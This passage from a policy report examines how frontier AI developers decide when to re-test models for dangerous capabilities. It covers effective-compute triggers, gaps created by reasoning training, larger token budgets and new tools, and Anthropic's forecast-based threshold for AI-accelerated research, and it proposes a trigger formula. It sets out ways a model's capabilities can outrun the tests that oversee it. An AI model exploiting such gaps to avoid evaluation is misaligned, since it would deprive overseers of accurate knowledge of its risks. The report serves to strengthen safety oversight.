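Under either of the first two counts, the model stays below a 4× trigger, even though its ability on these tasks may be far beyond the danger level that the margin was meant to guard against. Epoch AI's central estimate of the gain for the first reasoning models is tenfold, and much of that gain came from longer answers. If training alone supplied half of it on a logarithmic scale (a factor of about 3.2), the increase would still be 9.5-fold.

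Anthropic's 2023 definition of effective compute covered improvements in fine-tuning, so a correct estimate would have included this gain. But the gain is hard to measure. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute by tracking capabilities, for example through loss on a test set, and its later figures for three versions of Claude Sonnet show that reasoning training hardly changes that loss. The previous test would not have revealed what reasoning training could add either, because the policy allowed only for later post-training that cost less than 1 per cent of the model's total training cost. In this example, reinforcement learning takes about 9 per cent of the total compute. Only the three-month rule would have required a new test, possibly several weeks after staff began to use the model.

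A larger token budget or a new tool can raise capability without raising effective compute. The low end of Ord's estimate for a hundredfold increase in inference is a ninefold gain, which already exceeds a sixfold margin. *Beyond Training* adds that a model with modest abilities of its own can become a powerful agent when given tools and lasting memory.

### What companies use now

Anthropic began to loosen its rule in October 2024. It kept the fourfold multiple but extended the three-month limit to six months, because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and develop better methods. It also dropped the sixfold margin, arguing that the science of testing was too immature for anyone to know how large a margin should be.

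The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 contains no compute multiple. Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It sets deadlines for published risk analyses, which rely on tests, but not for the tests themselves. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must separately analyse any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to analyse that model.

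These rules allow delays. A Risk Report can have a cutoff date up to 30 days before publication, so a model that enters internal use just after the cutoff could go seven months without being covered, unless Anthropic decides that the 30-day rule applies. The August 2026 report covered models only up to 15 July. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

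A developer can also publish a weak analysis on time. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties assessment to events. OpenAI assesses every frontier model it plans to release, major agents it uses only internally, and existing models when the conditions of use change significantly. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes automated tests that the company can run often, with deeper checks on whether those tests measure the right things. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026. The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases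 for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would cover the model in the worked example at any level of compute.

Google DeepMind dropped the sixfold figure in its February 2025 revision. It now promises to test regularly, with an alert level low enough to give a warning before the next round of tests. It says it may test more often if progress speeds up. In September 2025 it extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research.

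None of these documents gives a token budget for the tests, and they differ in how they account for better ways of using a model that are found after testing. OpenAI tests its models at their highest settings with the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on what users may achieve. Google DeepMind tries to give models suitable tools during tests. Anthropic's two rules for separate analyses don't mention new tools or larger budgets for a model it has already analysed.

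The threshold itself can depend on the tools a model has. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", so a test without those tools could not have settled whether Astra had reached it.

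*The Inference Gap* proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call to a model, and test for dangerous abilities at that maximum. Regulators would then have a simple rule that any increase in the maximum requires a new test. But an agent may call a model hundreds of times during one task, so the declared budget should cover the whole task.

### A threshold met by forecast

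Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Models meet it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company can also meet it on the basis of a forecast, because the other criterion is to "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate. If effective compute used to grow ninefold in a given period, doubling that rate would mean 81-fold growth in the same period.

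The doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for much of it and if further acceleration seems likely. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not qualify, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. A company would therefore be below the threshold if AI wrote most of its code but capabilities rose at a constant rate, the position Google DeepMind described in October.

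*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows Anthropic's position through three securities filings. On 26 October the company warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

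The case for using a forecast is that measurements come late. By the time benchmark scores reveal a faster trend, the research behind it is finished, and its results may already be in use in the next round. Measurements can also be too imprecise to show whether research has accelerated past a given threshold. In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold. METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report, according to Zinner, and most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the twofold threshold by mid-July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's later assessment that the company had since crossed it. But METR's estimates varied so widely with the method that proof of a twofold acceleration could take a long time.

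Forecasts can be badly wrong too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, compared with METR's main estimate of 1.9. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the filing doesn't name the future models or say how much acceleration the company expects from them, and Anthropic had METR leave its forecasts out of the public assessment. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) mentions the sceptical view that a company preparing to sell shares may benefit from announcing that its AI will soon improve itself.

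Crossing the threshold has few automatic consequences. If a model crosses it and the Risk Report covering that model is heavily redacted, Anthropic must obtain an outside review. But the company did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have crossed the threshold, so it is unclear whether this duty applies yet. The policy requires a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety measures could keep up.

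### The costs of acting too early or too late

Acting too early wastes money and attention. Repeated tests can displace better ones, as Anthropic found with its three-month schedule. Safeguards are a bigger burden than tests. OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20 per cent, according to Constantin. A pause can also give competitors an advantage. If a developer acts too late, people inside or outside the company may already be using a dangerous ability when the test reveals it.

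A test costs much less than a pause, so it should take less evidence of danger to justify one. Suppose a test costs $100,000, a pause costs $10 million, and acting in time would prevent $100 million of damage. The test is worthwhile if the chance that the model has become dangerous is above 0.1 per cent, but the pause is worthwhile only if that chance is above 10 per cent. A forecast that is too uncertain to justify a pause can therefore be a good reason to test.

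### Setting a trigger

A developer can start by recording the conditions of the last full test: the model's weights, its post-training, its tools and the largest token budget. It then adds up what has changed since, in orders of magnitude:

x = log₁₀(compute growth) + log₁₀(efficiency gain) + log₁₀(post-training gain) + h × log₁₀(budget growth)

Here compute growth and the efficiency gain refer to pre-training, and h is roughly 0.5 to 1, as in the earlier forecasting formula. A 4× trigger corresponds to an x of 0.6. In the worked example, pre-training compute and methods contribute 0.48, and reasoning training without longer answers contributes 0.5. A tenfold larger token budget adds another 0.5 to 1. The total is 1.5 to 2, or a 30- to 95-fold increase. Because every term except the first is an estimate, the developer should use the high end of each range.

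A new reinforcement learning run, a major new tool, a higher maximum budget, or the start of internal use should require at least a quick automated test, whatever the sum. A full test should follow if the quick one gives a warning or x passes the trigger. The developer also needs a time limit between tests, in case it has missed a change, and should shorten that limit when progress speeds up. For a fourfold increase, the limit would be about six months at the slower rate in the first table and three months at the faster rate.

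The trigger is out of date if the tests behind it can no longer measure progress. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that models have reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability, so those tests would not show further improvement. The trigger may also be out of date if a model beats the developer's own forecast by more than the safety margin. In 2023 Anthropic promised to make such a forecast before every training run, which would make this check easy. Developers should also compare the test conditions with actual use. If customers routinely run a model with more tokens or better tools than the testers did, the last test no longer describes the model as they use it.
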